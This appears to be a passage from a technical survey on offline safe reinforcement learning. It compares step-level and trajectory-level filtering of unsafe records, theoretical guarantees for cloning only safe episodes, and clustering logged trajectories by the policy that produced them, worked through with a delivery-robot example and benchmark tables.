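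If the gap counts as a truncation, the learner uses other episodes that passed through the same state to estimate the value of what follows. In this log those are the 450 successful trips. If no other episode has an action from that state, no data supports the estimate. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines this situation in a simple two-dimensional world. The learner trained on simulated runs that followed the world's true rules but stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. Some states then appeared only as the last state of a run, so training used their values in targets but never corrected them. The value estimates exploded and learning failed. Correcting the values at those states alone fixed the problem. Those runs had no safety filter, but deleting a transition can create the same kind of state.

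Masking a transition avoids inventing a value, but the transition before it then leads to a state with no usable successor, so it must be masked too. Applied consistently, this removes everything from the start of the episode up to the fall, which is most of the trajectory.

One repair does work in the example, which is to treat the gap as terminal and assign it the 101-point loss from the fall step. The average then returns to −3, but the log still contains the fall in a shorter form. The worst repair is to close the gap by joining the steps on either side. This creates a transition that never happened, in which the robot is at the top of the stairs in one record and at the bottom in the next.

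Another approach is to limit how far a value estimate can rise for actions that the safe data hardly contain. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, first clone a policy $\pi_b$ from safe data, with a little probability added to every action so that none has exactly zero. They then replace the maximum in the target with an average weighted by that policy:

$$y = r + \mathbf{1}(s')\,\gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda} .$$

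Suppose one action appears in the safe data 98% of the time and has an estimated value of 5, while the other appears 2% of the time and has a mistaken estimate of 8. Ordinary Q-learning would use 8. The weighted version gives about 5.3 with $\lambda = 1$ but 7.6 with $\lambda = 0.1$, so its protection against the mistaken estimate depends on $\lambda$.

On a small grid with holes, ordinary Q-learning trained without visits to the holes overestimated the values next to them, while the weighted version kept those values low. On a cart-pole balancing task, the new method did well in four of six settings. It was too cautious to perform well in the other two, which Lim and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of the behaviour policy.

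They define their safe dataset as one containing only transitions that visit no unsafe state. Their dataset experiments, however, used whole trajectories that stayed safe throughout. The experiments therefore show how the method performs when actions are missing from the safe data, but not how it performs on a log with violations cut out of the middle.

### Keeping or dropping whole trajectories

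Removing whole trajectories leaves no gaps in the remaining episodes and keeps manoeuvres intact. Steering around a hazard can take dozens of steps, and no single step is safe or unsafe on its own.

Some methods need complete trajectories to calculate their training inputs. A decision transformer is a policy that predicts the next action from recent steps and two running totals, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. When it runs, the user sets the initial remaining cost to the budget. But few logged trajectories have exactly that total cost, so the policy has had little training on the number it receives. To solve this, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep only trajectories with $C(\tau) \le \kappa$, then add the unused budget, $\kappa - C(\tau)$, to every remaining-cost figure in the trajectory. With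 a budget of 10 and a trajectory whose total cost is 4, the remaining cost runs from 10 down to 6 instead of from 4 down to 0, so every safe trajectory, however low its cost, becomes an example of what to do with a budget of 10.

B2R stayed within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, but it combined the filter with the shifted counter and a modified network, so this result doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Deleting single costly transitions would have broken the first two steps, because every trajectory, even the most unsafe, would then have had a total cost of zero.

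Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to reward in *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering*. They argue that a transition's own reward is a poor guide to its quality because results depend on sequences of actions. They therefore score each episode by its average reward, keep all transitions from episodes above the dataset's mean, and discard the rest. Their experiments used D4RL, which has no safety constraint, so the results support the argument about sequences but provide no evidence about violations.

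Whole-trajectory filters waste good data. If a robot drives well for 179 steps and falls on the 180th, the filter discards all 180. In the DSRL tasks that Haroon and Fleming used, between 9% and 52% of trajectories were safe, and the filter discarded the rest.

The discarded episodes can also hold the only examples of recovering from a violation. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, therefore filter in almost the opposite way. They train one policy to do the task and another to take over when a violation looks likely. For the second policy, they drop the trajectories that never reach the goal, and then some of the successful ones that have no violations. This leaves mostly episodes in which the robot arm broke a rule and still finished the task. They also set to zero the cost of the last violating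 step before a return to safety, so that training favours recovery.

In a pick-and-place task with equal amounts of expert and random data, this system succeeded 94% of the time at an average cost of 1.4, compared with 91% and 4.5 for the most successful competing method. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the competing methods had no recovery policy. But a trajectory filter with a budget of zero would have deleted the episodes that the recovery policy learned from.

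### An experiment with exact safety values

It could be that small cuts fail only because nobody can label single steps accurately. Haroon and Fleming tested this by giving a step-by-step method exact information from the simulator. Their method doesn't delete transitions outright. It clones with weights, giving each transition the weight

$$w = e^{A/\beta},$$

where $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how far the step improved the safety value, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights differ. They capped the weights at 20. A weight near zero has almost the same effect as deletion.

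They used two exact values: the actual cost at each state, and the discounted sum of the costs that followed it in the log. In another variant, the value also depended on the action. They trained it on the true future costs and used a learned dynamics model to predict where each alternative action would lead.

The table compares these with filters on nine tasks. In the first five, a simulated robot moves under a speed limit, and in the last four, a small robot drives to a goal among hazards. The figures are average episode costs, and the budget is 20 for the first five tasks and 25 for the last four.

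| Task | Clone everything | Weighted steps, exact current cost | Weighted steps, action-aware value | Safe segments only | Safe trajectories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 106 | 235 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 24 | 0 | 33 | 5 |
| Ant | 175 | 169 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| Hopper | 131 | 85 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 92 | 19 | 32 | 27 | 37 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 31 | 9 |
| CarGoal2 | 38 | 38 | 39 | 46 | 16 |
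| PointGoal1 | 37 | 35 | 32 | 39 | 13 |
| PointGoal2 | 77 | 84 | 50 | 81 | 21 |
| Tasks within budget | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Weighting by the exact current cost kept no more tasks within budget than cloning everything. Its cost on HalfCheetah was 235, and although this varied a lot between runs, the low end of the 95% interval is about 43, twice the budget. Weighting by the exact sum of future costs did slightly worse, with one task within budget and costs of 297 on HalfCheetah and 251 on Ant.

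Haroon and Fleming conclude that weighting single steps causes the trouble, because it breaks up behaviour that is only safe as a whole. The action-aware results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Weighting single steps by the action-aware value reduced cost to 0 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Ant, and on Ant it earned as much reward as cloning everything. The two "exact" values measured cost exactly but did not identify the mistakes, because current cost is zero until the violation and future cost in the log depends on what the behaviour policy did next. The goal-seeking tasks give stronger evidence for removing whole trajectories. Even weighting by the action-aware value exceeded the budget on three of the four tasks, while cloning the safe trajectories met it on all four.

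Weights based on a value learned from clip comparisons did better than the exact ones, and the resulting policies stayed within budget on seven of the nine tasks. The learned value also penalises some of the steps leading up to a violation. However, the policies often got little reward. On HalfCheetah the reward was 544, compared with 2,170 for cloning the safe trajectories, and on Swimmer it was 15, compared with 119.

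PointGoal1 is an exception to the pattern. Before running further tests, Haroon and Fleming predicted in writing that no setting of the weights would meet the budget on the three goal-seeking tasks where weighting had failed. The prediction held on CarGoal2 and PointGoal2. On PointGoal1, sharpening the weights by lowering $\beta$ from 3 to 0.3 and then 0.1 cut the cost from 31 to 22 and then 16, within the budget of 25. The reward fell from 17.5 to 10.8, about what cloning the safe trajectories earned.

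### Why segments did so badly

Cloning the safe segments met the budget on two of the study's fifteen tasks, while cloning the safe trajectories met it on twelve. Both filters had exact labels. On all ten navigation tasks, the policy trained on safe segments had a higher average cost than the one trained on all the data, though some of the differences are small.

Haroon and Fleming again attribute the result to cutting up trajectories, which breaks up avoidance manoeuvres. A simpler explanation is that a segment filter can keep most of a careless robot's driving. Suppose the robot spends 60 of 1,000 steps inside hazards, in three bursts of 20. If the filter cuts the episode into 20 equal segments, the bursts touch at most six of them, so at least 14 segments of careless driving pass as safe. These can include the approach to each hazard. A trajectory filter would drop the whole episode. Both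 explanations predict the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Segments can still be a good unit for labelling. The PReSa method of Gong and colleagues labels segments but deletes none of them. Haroon and Fleming used clips of 10, 30 or 50 steps in their safety comparisons, but their filter always kept or dropped whole trajectories. The resulting policies were within budget on seven of the nine tasks with 10-step clips, and on eight with 30-step or 50-step clips.

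### Proposition 4

The same paper includes a proof that weighting single steps can fail however much safe data the log contains. Imagine a corridor of $T$ steps in which the state is just the step number. At each step the robot can take a safe action, which costs 0, or a risky one, which costs 1. The budget is zero, so one risky action makes the episode unsafe. A fraction $q$ of the logged trajectories, less than 1, come from an expert who always acts safely. The others come from a policy that picks the safe action with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the steps before. Over the whole log, the share of safe actions at each step is

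$$\bar{p} = q + (1-q)\,p .$$

Let $W$ be the weight of a safe action divided by the weight of a risky one. Proposition 4 of Haroon and Fleming states that the weighted clone takes the safe action at each step with probability

$$p' = \frac{\bar{p}\,W}{\bar{p}\,W + 1 - \bar{p}} .$$

The formula follows because the best-fitting weighted clone chooses each action in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its weight. The state contains no record of earlier actions, so the clone chooses independently at every step. In the log, a trajectory that has been safe for 500 steps almost certainly comes from the expert and will stay safe. The clone can't represent that connection, so its chance of a fully safe episode is $(p')^T$.

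Haroon and Fleming simulated the case $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, where $\bar{p}$ is 0.76. If the weights depend only on the state, both actions get the same weight ($W = 1$) because they lead to the same next state. The chance of a safe episode is then about 6% after ten steps and practically zero after a thousand. With $W = 20$, the cap in their experiments, it is still below one in a million after a thousand steps. For a 90% chance, $W$ would have to be about 3,000, and the required ratio grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. Keeping only the zero-cost trajectories leaves only safe actions in the data, so the clone never takes a risky one. This requires only one safe trajectory, which a log of $N$ trajectories contains with probability at least $1-(1-q)^N$.

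The proof doesn't cover outright deletion. Deleting every risky transition is the limit in which $W$ becomes infinite, and $p'$ is then exactly 1. Deleting single transitions works perfectly in this corridor, even if the log has no expert ($q = 0$). Without an expert, a trajectory filter would have almost nothing to keep if the corridor were long. The corridor is easy in one respect, because each violation is caused entirely by the action that incurred it. The case against deleting single transitions therefore rests on delayed harm, as with the braking car, and on experiments. The closest test in the study used all-or-nothing weights based on the learned safety value, and it kept four of the nine tasks within budget.

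In language models, filtering out small units of data can work better than filtering out large ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from training text, as a stand-in for knowledge that a developer might not want a model to have. Removing single tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents, and did less damage to its other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering increased the computing needed to reach a given level of medical ability about 7,000-fold. Their filter targeted a subject, and a medical term is medical wherever it occurs, but whether a robot's step towards the stairs is dangerous depends on what the robot does next.

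## How much safer is a policy that copies only the safe records?

Removing the 50 trips with a fall from the delivery robot's log lowers the clone's fall rate from 5% to 4.74%. On the DSRL benchmark, the same procedure cuts average cost by about three quarters. How much filtering helps depends mostly on whether the safe episodes were safe because of the logged policy's actions or because of luck.

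### What the clone learns

With unlimited data, cloning the safe episodes produces the policy

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(\text{action } a \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{episode safe}).$$

Let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy. Let $P_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode ends safe if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as before, and let $P_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the average of this over the actions that $\pi_0$ takes in $s$. Bayes' rule gives

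$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{P_{\text{safe}}(s)} .$$

The filter therefore raises the share of actions that are safer than average in their state and lowers the share of the others. It eliminates an action only if that action always leads to an unsafe episode.

The robot's only decision that matters is which route to take in the hall. The long route is always safe, the shortcut is safe 90% of the time, and 95% of all logged trips are safe. The clone takes the shortcut with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.474$, because 450 of the 950 trips left after filtering used it. The clone still falls on 10% of its shortcut trips, so its overall fall rate is 4.74%.

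The robot stayed upright on the 450 trips by luck. It behaved exactly as it did on the 50 trips where it fell, so the clone learns to take the shortcut but can't learn whatever kept the robot from falling. If we could identify all the hasty policy's trips, dropping them would bring the fall rate to zero.

### Russo's theorem

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that $\pi_+$ is never less safe than $\pi_0$ and showed what the improvement depends on. The key quantity is the action-influence,

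$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } P_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \text{ over the actions of } \pi_0}{P_{\text{safe}}(s)}\right)^2 .$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the choice of action in a state affects the chance of a safe episode. It is zero if all the logged actions are equally safe, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action in that state. For the robot in the hall, the chances of a safe episode under the two actions are 1 and 0.9, each 0.05 away from the mean of 0.95, so $I = (0.05/0.95)^2 \approx 0.0028$.

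Suppose the robot picks one action according to $\pi_+$ and then goes back to $\pi_0$. Russo's identity gives the relative gain in safety at every state:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,P_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - P_{\text{safe}}(s)}{P_{\text{safe}}(s)} \;=\; \sum_a \frac{(\pi_+(a \mid s)-\pi_0(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \;=\; I(s).$$

The middle expression is the χ² divergence, a measure of how far one policy is from another. So the gain, the change in the policy and the action-influence are equal. If the robot keeps following $\pi_+$ for the rest of the episode, the relative gain is at least $I(s)$. The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its gain is exactly $I$. Its chance of a safe trip rises from 95% to 95.26%, a relative increase of 0.28%.

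Russo also found the optimisation problem that filtering and cloning solve without anybody setting it up. Trust-region methods search for the best policy within a certain distance of the old one, because estimates from old data are reliable only near the behaviour that produced the data. Write $A(s,a) = P_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - P_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the advantage of an action, $d(s)$ for the expected number of visits to state $s$ per episode, and $d_+(s)$ for the same number in safe episodes only. Then $\pi_+$ solves

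$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\,I(s).$$

The objective is a first-order estimate of the gain in safety, and the constraint limits how far the policy may move. Up to a constant, the objective is the average product of two quantities, the relative change in each action's probability and its relative advantage $A(s,a)/P_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The constraint keeps the first from being larger overall than the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the objective is then largest when the two are equal, and the Bayes' rule update makes them equal.

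In most trust-region methods, an engineer chooses how far the policy may move. With filtering, this limit depends on the data and can be very small. Since $P_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ is at most 1, the filter can multiply an action's share by at most $1/P_{\text{safe}}(s)$. If only 1% of the robot's trips had used the long route, 90.1% of all trips would have been safe, and the clone would take the long route 1.1% of the time.

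This also provides a way to check a filter before deployment. One can train one clone on the whole log and another on the safe part, then measure the χ² divergence between them at the states in held-out safe trajectories. Summing the divergence over each trajectory and averaging across trajectories gives an estimate of the first-order gain. For the robot, the estimate would be about 0.0028, which would clearly show that the filter had hardly changed anything. Russo leaves open how well the check works in realistic training.

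### How luck limits the filter

The danger of the shortcut makes a large difference. The table varies it while half the log still comes from each route.

| Chance of a fall on the shortcut | Fall rate, cloning everything | Clone of safe trips takes the shortcut | Fall rate, cloning safe trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 49.7% | 0.497% |
| 10% | 5% | 47.4% | 4.74% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
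| 90% | 45% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Filtering by outcome helps least when accidents are rare, as the most serious ones usually are. In any task with a single decision, if no action fails more than a fraction $f$ of the time, the filter removes at most a fraction $f$ of the failures, because the formula for $\pi_+$ implies that every action keeps at least $1-f$ of its original share.

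Filtering again helps only if there is new data, because the log has no falls left to remove. Suppose engineers deployed the clone, recorded another 1,000 trips, filtered those, trained a new clone and kept repeating the process. Each round would multiply the odds of taking the shortcut by 0.9. The fall rate would drop below 1% after 21 rounds, by which time the robots would have fallen about 580 times.

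Researchers had already found this problem in methods that aim for a target reward, such as decision transformers. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a small gambling game in which the logging policy chose equally often among three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is risky, giving 1 half the time but averaging −2.5 because of its losses. A policy cloned from the episodes with a reward of 1 still picks the risky action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it gets.

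They proved that a policy trained this way can reliably reproduce an outcome only if selecting for that outcome doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. The robot's log does not meet this condition, because the shortcut is safe 90% of the time in reality but appears safe 100% of the time after filtering. Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the groups reflect the policy's choices but carry no information about chance events, then assigns each trajectory its group's average result. For the robot, this would ideally give all 500 shortcut trips a fall rate of 10%, including the 450 without a fall. In tests with random elements, where the best possible score was 1, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, while a decision transformer scored 0.80 and 0.57.

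Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a number on the effect of randomness. Suppose that at each step the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most $\epsilon$, that episodes last $H$ steps, and that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the logged episodes from each starting state reach the target reward. The policy's average reward then falls short of the target by at most

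$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2 .$$

A little randomness can do a lot of damage if good episodes are rare or long. The bound is zero if there is no randomness, the target is suitable and some episodes reach it.

These results sound more pessimistic than Russo's because they compare the policy with a target or with the best possible policy, while Russo compares it with the log. An example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows both comparisons. Suppose a log contains a careful action in 5% of episodes and a careless one in the other 95%. The careful action is safe 95% of the time, and the careless one is safe 5% of the time. Each action contributes the same number of safe episodes, so a policy cloned from the safe episodes picks each half the time. The share of safe episodes rises from 9.5% in the log to 50%, but a policy that was always careful would reach 95%.

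Without randomness in the environment, the filter can work perfectly. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, takes a wrong turn at each with probability 10%, and falls whenever it does. Then 35% of its trips are safe. None of these includes a wrong turn, so the clone never takes one and is always safe. The action-influence at the first junction is only 0.11, but the relative gain is 1.87 because the clone also avoids wrong turns at the other nine.

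Text generation is similar. Russo points out that each token a language model chooses is added to the text with no chance event in between. If a fixed rule determines which outputs are acceptable, a model that exactly cloned the acceptable ones would never break the rule, but actual fine-tuning clones them only approximately.

### Where the guarantee stops

Russo's guarantee applies to exact conditioning, meaning a clone that reproduces $\pi_+$ perfectly. A real clone learns from limited data and makes mistakes. Let $\Delta$ be its excess prediction error, summed over a trajectory. Russo shows that its chance of a safe episode differs from that of $\pi_+$ by at most

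$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2},$$

where $M$ measures the mismatch between the states that $\pi_+$ visits and the states in the safe trajectories. If transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, $M$ is 1. Luck makes it larger. In the earlier example where the robot's wheels sometimes slip before the stairs, slips are underrepresented in the filtered log, and $M$ is about 1.29.

The bound is loose for long episodes. With $M = 1$, an excess error of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps gives $\Delta = 0.1$, and the chance of a safe episode could be up to 22 percentage points lower than the theory predicts. For the delivery robot, the filter raised that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point.

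The theorem assumes that the behaviour policy chooses its action from the current state alone. In a mixed log, which several policies produced, this holds only if the state includes the history of the episode. Suppose a delivery involves two corners, cutting a corner costs 8, and the budget is 10. One policy cuts only the first corner, and another cuts only the second. Every logged trip costs 8, which is within budget, so the filter removes nothing. A clone that sees only the robot's position cuts each corner half the time, independently. It cuts both in a quarter of its trips, at a cost of 16, so only 75% of its trips are safe. A clone that remembered the first corner would avoid cutting both.

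The guarantee is also about the chance of staying within budget, whereas the constrained decision process limits the average cost. Filtering can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose the budget is 10 and one route always costs 12, while another costs nothing in nine trips out of ten and 200 in the tenth. If the log has equally many trips by each route, 45% of its trips are within budget and the average cost is 16. The filter keeps only trips by the second route, so the clone always takes that route. It stays within budget 90% of the time, but its average cost is 20.

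Russo makes the guarantee apply to averages by keeping trajectories at random, with a probability that depends on their score. For costs, this means keeping each trajectory with probability $1 - C(\tau)/C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. In the example, this would lower the average cost only from 16 to about 15.9.

A hard cutoff usually separates behaviours more sharply than this. Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine pay out erratically and average 0.5, while one pays steadily and averages 0.9. Cloning only the plays above a moderately high threshold favours the steady machine. Raising the threshold further eventually favours the erratic ones, since they produce most of the highest payouts. A very strict cost budget could select erratic behaviour in the same way.

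### BC-Safe against cloning everything

Liu and colleagues compared BC-Safe with cloning the whole dataset on all the DSRL tasks. The table gives the average cost, as a multiple of the budget, and the average reward, scaled so that 1 is the highest recorded.

| Suite | Cost, cloning everything | Cost, BC-Safe | Reward, cloning everything | Reward, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
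| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Cloning everything stayed within budget on only 7 of the 38 tasks, against 31 for BC-Safe.

Liu and colleagues list somewhat different averages for a selection of 23 tasks. Average cost fell from 2.30 to 0.60 on SafetyGymnasium and from 3.35 to 0.84 on BulletSafetyGym, but only from 2.09 to 1.20 on MetaDrive. The MetaDrive average makes the filter look worse at driving than it was, because it covers only three datasets and one of them, with hard roads and sparse traffic, has a cost of 3.25. BC-Safe's average cost is about 0.25 on the eight driving datasets other than that one.

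In the outlier, filtering made the policy worse. Cloning every record gave a lower cost, 1.80, and a higher reward. Exact conditioning can't reduce the chance of a safe episode, so either the filtered clone was a poor copy of $\pi_+$ or its average cost rose while its chance of staying within budget did not fall. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations, and with only three training runs, one bad run could account for much of the increase.

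Haroon and Fleming repeated the comparison in 2026 on fifteen of the tasks, with one budget per task and five training runs for BC-Safe. BC-Safe stayed within budget on 12 tasks and cloning everything on 2. The nine running and goal-seeking tasks appeared in the comparison of filter sizes above. The other six have a budget of 25 and gave these average costs:

| Task | Cloning everything | BC-Safe |
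|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 51 | 20 |
| PointButton2 | 67 | 33 |
| CarButton1 | 43 | 22 |
| CarButton2 | 45 | 22 |
| PointCircle1 | 156 | 5 |
| PointCircle2 | 159 | 44 |

BC-Safe met a budget of 10 on all five of the additional tasks from BulletSafetyGym, while cloning the whole dataset met it on only one, a car-running task. In that task, 54% of the trajectories were over budget, but the clone's average cost was only 0.7. The network probably learned to output a typical action instead of reproducing the full spread, which can make a policy safer than its data.

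The improvement came from which trajectories the filter kept, not from training on fewer of them. When Haroon and Fleming cloned random selections of the same size, the resulting policies exceeded the budget on 14 of the 15 main tasks.

They also counted how often single episodes went over budget, which is closer to what Russo's theorem is about. Pooled over the 15 tasks, the chance was at most 62.7% for cloning everything and 24.3% for BC-Safe, with 90% confidence in each limit. This is a large reduction, but the BC-Safe policies may still go over budget even though they were trained only on trajectories within it. On PointGoal2, the average cost was 21, below the budget of 25, but up to 35% of episodes may still exceed the budget.

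On the four goal-seeking tasks, a good part of BC-Safe's added safety came from making less progress towards the goals. Its total cost was 57% to 72% lower than that of a policy cloned from all the records, but its reward was also 35% to 53% lower. The robot did learn to move more carefully, since its cost per unit of reward fell by 31% to 43%. On several of the running tasks, cost fell without a similar loss of reward. The simulated Ant's cost, for example, fell from 175 to 6 while its reward went from 2,876 to 2,871.

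### Why filtering did more here than at the stairs

DSRL's data come from policies trained under many different cost limits, so the policies differ widely in how often they exceed a given budget. The episodes are also long, so luck has less effect on whether an episode stays within budget. Suppose a reckless policy has a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each of 1,000 steps and a careful one has a 1% chance, independently at each step. Their average costs are 50 and 10. With a budget of 25, the reckless policy has less than a one in a thousand chance of staying within budget, and the careful one has less than a one in a thousand chance of exceeding it. The budget test then separates the two policies almost perfectly, as in the bottom row of the table of fall rates. Real violations come in bursts, so luck matters more than in this calculation, but still far less than for a robot that either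 falls once or doesn't.

The simulators' mostly deterministic physics also helps, because when the same actions from the same state always give the same result, the policy can repeat a safe trajectory. Paster and colleagues note that this determinism hides the weakness of selecting by outcome in most offline benchmarks.

The current state can also make up for a missing history. A running robot observes its own speed, and a slow robot is probably in an episode from a cautious policy. A clone that starts slowly therefore keeps reaching states in which the robots in the training data usually stayed slow, so it is less likely to mix two styles as the corner-cutting robot did.

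If this explanation is right, filtering should help more where cost depends on the policy's own choices than where it depends on circumstances. The DSRL results fit that. In the five running tasks with a speed limit, the filter reduced the average cost ratio from 6.4 to 0.5, or by 92%. In the four goal-seeking tasks, where some episodes happen to start with a clear path, it reduced the ratio from 1.08 to 0.53, or by 51%. This comparison is imperfect because the goal-seeking policies started much closer to the budget and had less excess cost to remove.

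How much safer the policy becomes also depends on what is in the logs. In each of the datasets that Haroon and Fleming used, about half or more of the trajectories were over budget, so there was a lot of bad behaviour to remove. A company's log of ordinary deliveries would probably contain few accidents, most of them from policies whose risky behaviour usually doesn't cause one. For such a log, the robot at the stairs is a better guide than the benchmark.

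## Can records be sorted by the policy that produced them, and does the source matter?

Keeping only the careful policy's 500 trips would reduce the delivery robot's fall rate to zero, compared with 4.74% after an outcome filter, but would discard half the log.

### Sorting by label

If every episode is labelled with its policy, sorting is easy, but judging each policy is harder. Fifty falls in 500 trips leave little doubt that the hasty policy is unsafe. But a software release with the same 10% risk and only 20 logged trips would have a 12% chance of recording no falls. Even the careful policy's 500 trips without a fall show only, with 95% confidence, that it falls on fewer than about 0.6% of trips. The comparison also assumes that the policies did similar work. A careful robot on wet floors may fall more often than a hasty one on dry floors.

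Where labels are missing, other information such as release dates, machine numbers or staff rosters can sometimes replace them. Hu and colleagues needed the true sources of four D4RL datasets to score their clustering methods, but the datasets didn't label them. They knew that each file held a medium policy's data followed by an expert's, so they used the rewards to find where one ended and the other began. They estimated an error of at most five episodes.

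### Clustering trajectories by policy

If nothing else in the log identifies the source, the only evidence left is how each policy behaved. PG-Kmeans, one of two methods that Hu and colleagues propose, looks for the $k$ policies that together best explain the recorded actions:

$$\max_{w,\,\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij} \sum_{t} \log \pi_j(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ belongs to group $j$ and 0 otherwise, and every trajectory belongs to exactly one group. The environment's probabilities do not appear because they are the same for every policy.

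The algorithm splits the trajectories into random groups and trains a clone on each. It then moves every trajectory to the group whose clone gives its actions the highest probability, retrains the clones, and repeats until no trajectory moves. The process always ends, and took at most 20 rounds in the experiments, but the final grouping can be bad. On one dataset, a single run succeeded only a quarter of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the highest objective value. They also start with more groups than needed and merge the most similar ones.

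The second method, CAAE, trains one network to compress each trajectory into a short code and another to predict the trajectory's actions from the code and the current state. Training pulls each code towards one of $k$ centres, which define the groups. CAAE is more stable than the first method and runs faster on most tasks.

The table shows how closely the groups match the true sources, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The first four tasks are D4RL datasets that mix two policies. The other four are small artificial worlds with three to five policies each, where the reward is always zero.

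| Task | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Grouping by total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |

In Pathfollowing, three policies steer a ball to the same point by different routes, and they differ only near the start. One network can imitate all three almost as well as three networks can, so separating them barely improves the objective. The delivery robot's two policies also differ in only one decision, in the hall. A person who knew about the stairs could easily sort the trips, but a clustering algorithm might not. In Extra, the policies differ in whether they visit two special squares, and on some maps two of them take nearly the same path.

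The problem can also have more than one correct answer. Suppose a log contains short trips in a kitchen and in a hall, some slow and some fast, with all four combinations equally common. A slow policy and a fast policy would explain the log perfectly. So would one policy that is slow in the kitchen and fast in the hall, together with another that does the reverse. Dropping the fast policy would remove all the fast driving, but dropping either policy in the second explanation would leave fast driving in one room.

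In an early version of the Takeball world, each source policy fetched a ball with a particular number, and the balls changed places between episodes. The network almost always grouped trajectories by the ball's position rather than its number, because going to a fixed place is easier to learn than finding a numbered ball. It grouped them by source policy only when it started from a grouping already close to the correct one.

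The formal version of the problem assumes deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Two trajectories with different actions in the same state must then have different sources. Hu and colleagues show that sorting trajectories under this rule is as hard as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, a problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. If policies can act at random, different actions in the same state don't prove that the sources differ. The robot's log, for example, could have come from one policy that chose at random in the hall.

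Grouping records by the wrong source may not matter much for a safety filter. If clustering split the coin-tossing policy's trips into long-route trips and shortcut trips, the groups would be wrong about the source, but dropping the shortcut group would still prevent every fall. Similarly, if two policies behave identically on some trips, swapping those trips between groups barely changes what a clone learns from them. Wrong groupings mostly distort the cost estimates, because spreading one bad policy's accidents over two groups makes both look only moderately unsafe.

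Clustering also doesn't show which group is safe, so someone still has to check at least a sample from each group for unsafe behaviour. Hu and colleagues measured only reward. Policies from PG-Kmeans scored 83 on HalfCheetah and 87 on Hopper, compared with 56 and 52 for policies cloned from the whole dataset. But policies cloned from only the tenth of the data with the highest reward scored 90 and 111.

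### Finding one policy's records from a few examples

Often it is enough to find the records of one trusted policy, without sorting the whole log. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, using a small set of known examples, between 0.1% and 0.4% of the size of the log. In a log of 1,000 trips, that would be at most four, which is probably too few to train on, but engineers could run the careful software for another day to collect more.

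Wang and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that the trusted policy produced a given state-action pair. Training also requires counterexamples, and none are labelled, so they make them by pairing states with actions from other moments, other records or a random generator. They average the classifier's estimates over each trajectory and use a majority vote among several classifiers to keep or discard each trajectory whole. The trajectories they keep become the examples for the next round, and the process repeats until the selection changes by less than 2%. They then train the final policy by behavioural cloning on the selected trajectories.

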